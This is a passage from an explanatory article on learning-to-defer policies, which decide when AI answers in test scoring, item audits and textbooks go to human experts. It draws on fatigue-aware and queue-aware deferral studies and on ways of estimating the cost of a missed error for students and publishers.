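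They replayed 200 real answers from each of three annotators. The combined accuracy of person and model was 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points higher than with a system that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In simulations using the same annotators' accuracy curves, most of the benefit came from learning how accuracy usually changes during a session. Withholding all feedback on the expert's answers lowered combined accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from her usual pattern, but a system that rarely sends her cases will not detect when she recovers. The researchers also warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers.

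In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) link an expert's accuracy to the number of cases she has already handled. In one of their curves, accuracy starts at 90 per cent, peaks at 100 per cent early in the session, falls to 85 per cent after three eighths of the full workload and levels off near 70 per cent. With *c*/*L* at 0.083, the expert should see cases with model confidence below 0.917 at her peak, but only those below 0.617 at the end. Their system also sets minimum and maximum workloads. It beat earlier methods at every level of coverage on four image collections. However, all the experts were simulated, and none recovered during a session.

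*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for delay, by raising the penalty for a review as the queue grows. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, and the experts have a 35 per cent chance of finishing a case in each round. If waiting carried no penalty, a case would go to an expert when the model's accuracy was below 0.75. In the final round, the paper's formula lowers this threshold to 0.69 when the queue is empty and 0.09 when seven cases are waiting.

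This suits a testing company that must return scores by a deadline. In an item audit, the publisher can keep doubtful items out of use until experts review them, so delay does less harm if the publisher has enough other items.

The study also found that the models' answers to medical exam questions were often wrong even when all 20 runs agreed. On these questions, a policy that treated the share of matching runs as the true probability that an answer was correct had 20 to 65 times the avoidable cost of the best policy that learned from expert reviews. The difference was much smaller on two sets of mathematics problems, where the share of matching runs was more informative.

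The learning policies that Saketos and colleagues recommend start by treating the model as unreliable at every confidence level, and accept its answers only after enough reviews show otherwise. A policy that relied on the average so far could wrongly accept answers at some level because of misleading early reviews, and the reviews that would correct the error would then stop. But the recommended policies also assume that experts are always right and that accuracy at each level never changes, so a school would still need an audit sample to detect a later decline.

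None of these studies tested grading students' work or checking items against skills. Until one does, a school or publisher can more easily justify a threshold set by the cost rule and combined with an audit sample.

### What a missed error costs

*L* is the hardest quantity to estimate, partly because the organisation that pays for the review rarely bears the whole loss. Suppose 1,000 students get a practice item with the wrong skill statement, and one in ten loses five minutes on work at the wrong level. The students lose 500 minutes in total, while the publisher may lose only the ten minutes it takes to correct the statement. With the fallible reviewer, the cut-off is 0.07 if *L* is 500 and 0.65 if it is 10. A publisher that counts only its own loss would review none of the reading flags.

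The publisher only has to judge whether *L*, the loss from a remaining fault, is above or below the break-even point, so it doesn't need an exact figure. Reviewing the lenient prompt's reading flags is worthwhile if *L* is more than 56 minutes of reviewer time. For the mathematics flags, the break-even point is under 10 minutes.

On a graduation test, the loss from a one-point error depends on the student's total. A student who wrongly fails and has to take a 60-hour remedial course loses 3,600 minutes, but the same error would make no difference to someone 20 points above the pass mark. A testing program can include this in *L* by multiplying the 3,600 minutes by the chance that an error changes the result. That chance should account for large errors as well as small ones. Otherwise, the program would assign almost no value to finding an essay that wrongly received a zero if the student's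 total was well below the pass mark.

Suppose half of the possible errors for a student just below the line would change her result, so that *L* is 1,800. The fallible reviewer's cut-off is then 0.062, close to the minimum of 0.059 that applies however large the loss is. If a second reader had to confirm every change, and the two made mistakes independently, *f* would fall to 0.0025, *d* to 0.64, and the cut-off to below 0.01. For high-stakes decisions, adding a second reader can therefore help much more than raising the confidence threshold.

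A wrongly failed student bears most of the loss herself, although she may be able to appeal. A mistaken pass harms the student later, and it also harms teachers or employers who rely on the result. Appeals rarely concern mistaken passes, so a testing program should not estimate *L* from appeals alone.

Adding up losses across different people is also open to objection. Skipping 720 five-minute reviews saves reviewers 3,600 minutes, the same amount of time one student loses on the remedial course, but she has no reason to accept that exchange. A state could instead have a person reread the work of every student who fails, as the New Jersey union president proposed, and use the cost rule only for the remaining answers.

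A textbook error reaches many more people than a test-scoring error. Suppose 50,000 students use a book over its lifetime, and a wrong definition makes one in 100 of them lose ten minutes, for a total of 5,000 minutes. At five minutes a page, an editor could read all 283 pages of the Romanian computer science textbook in 1,415 minutes. If she corrected one such error and introduced none, the reading would save more time than it took.

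Most of that loss falls on students and on the teachers who have to explain the correction. The publisher pays for an erratum or a new printing and may lose sales if schools stop trusting the book. The same error has a smaller *L* in an online edition because the publisher can correct every copy on the day someone reports it.
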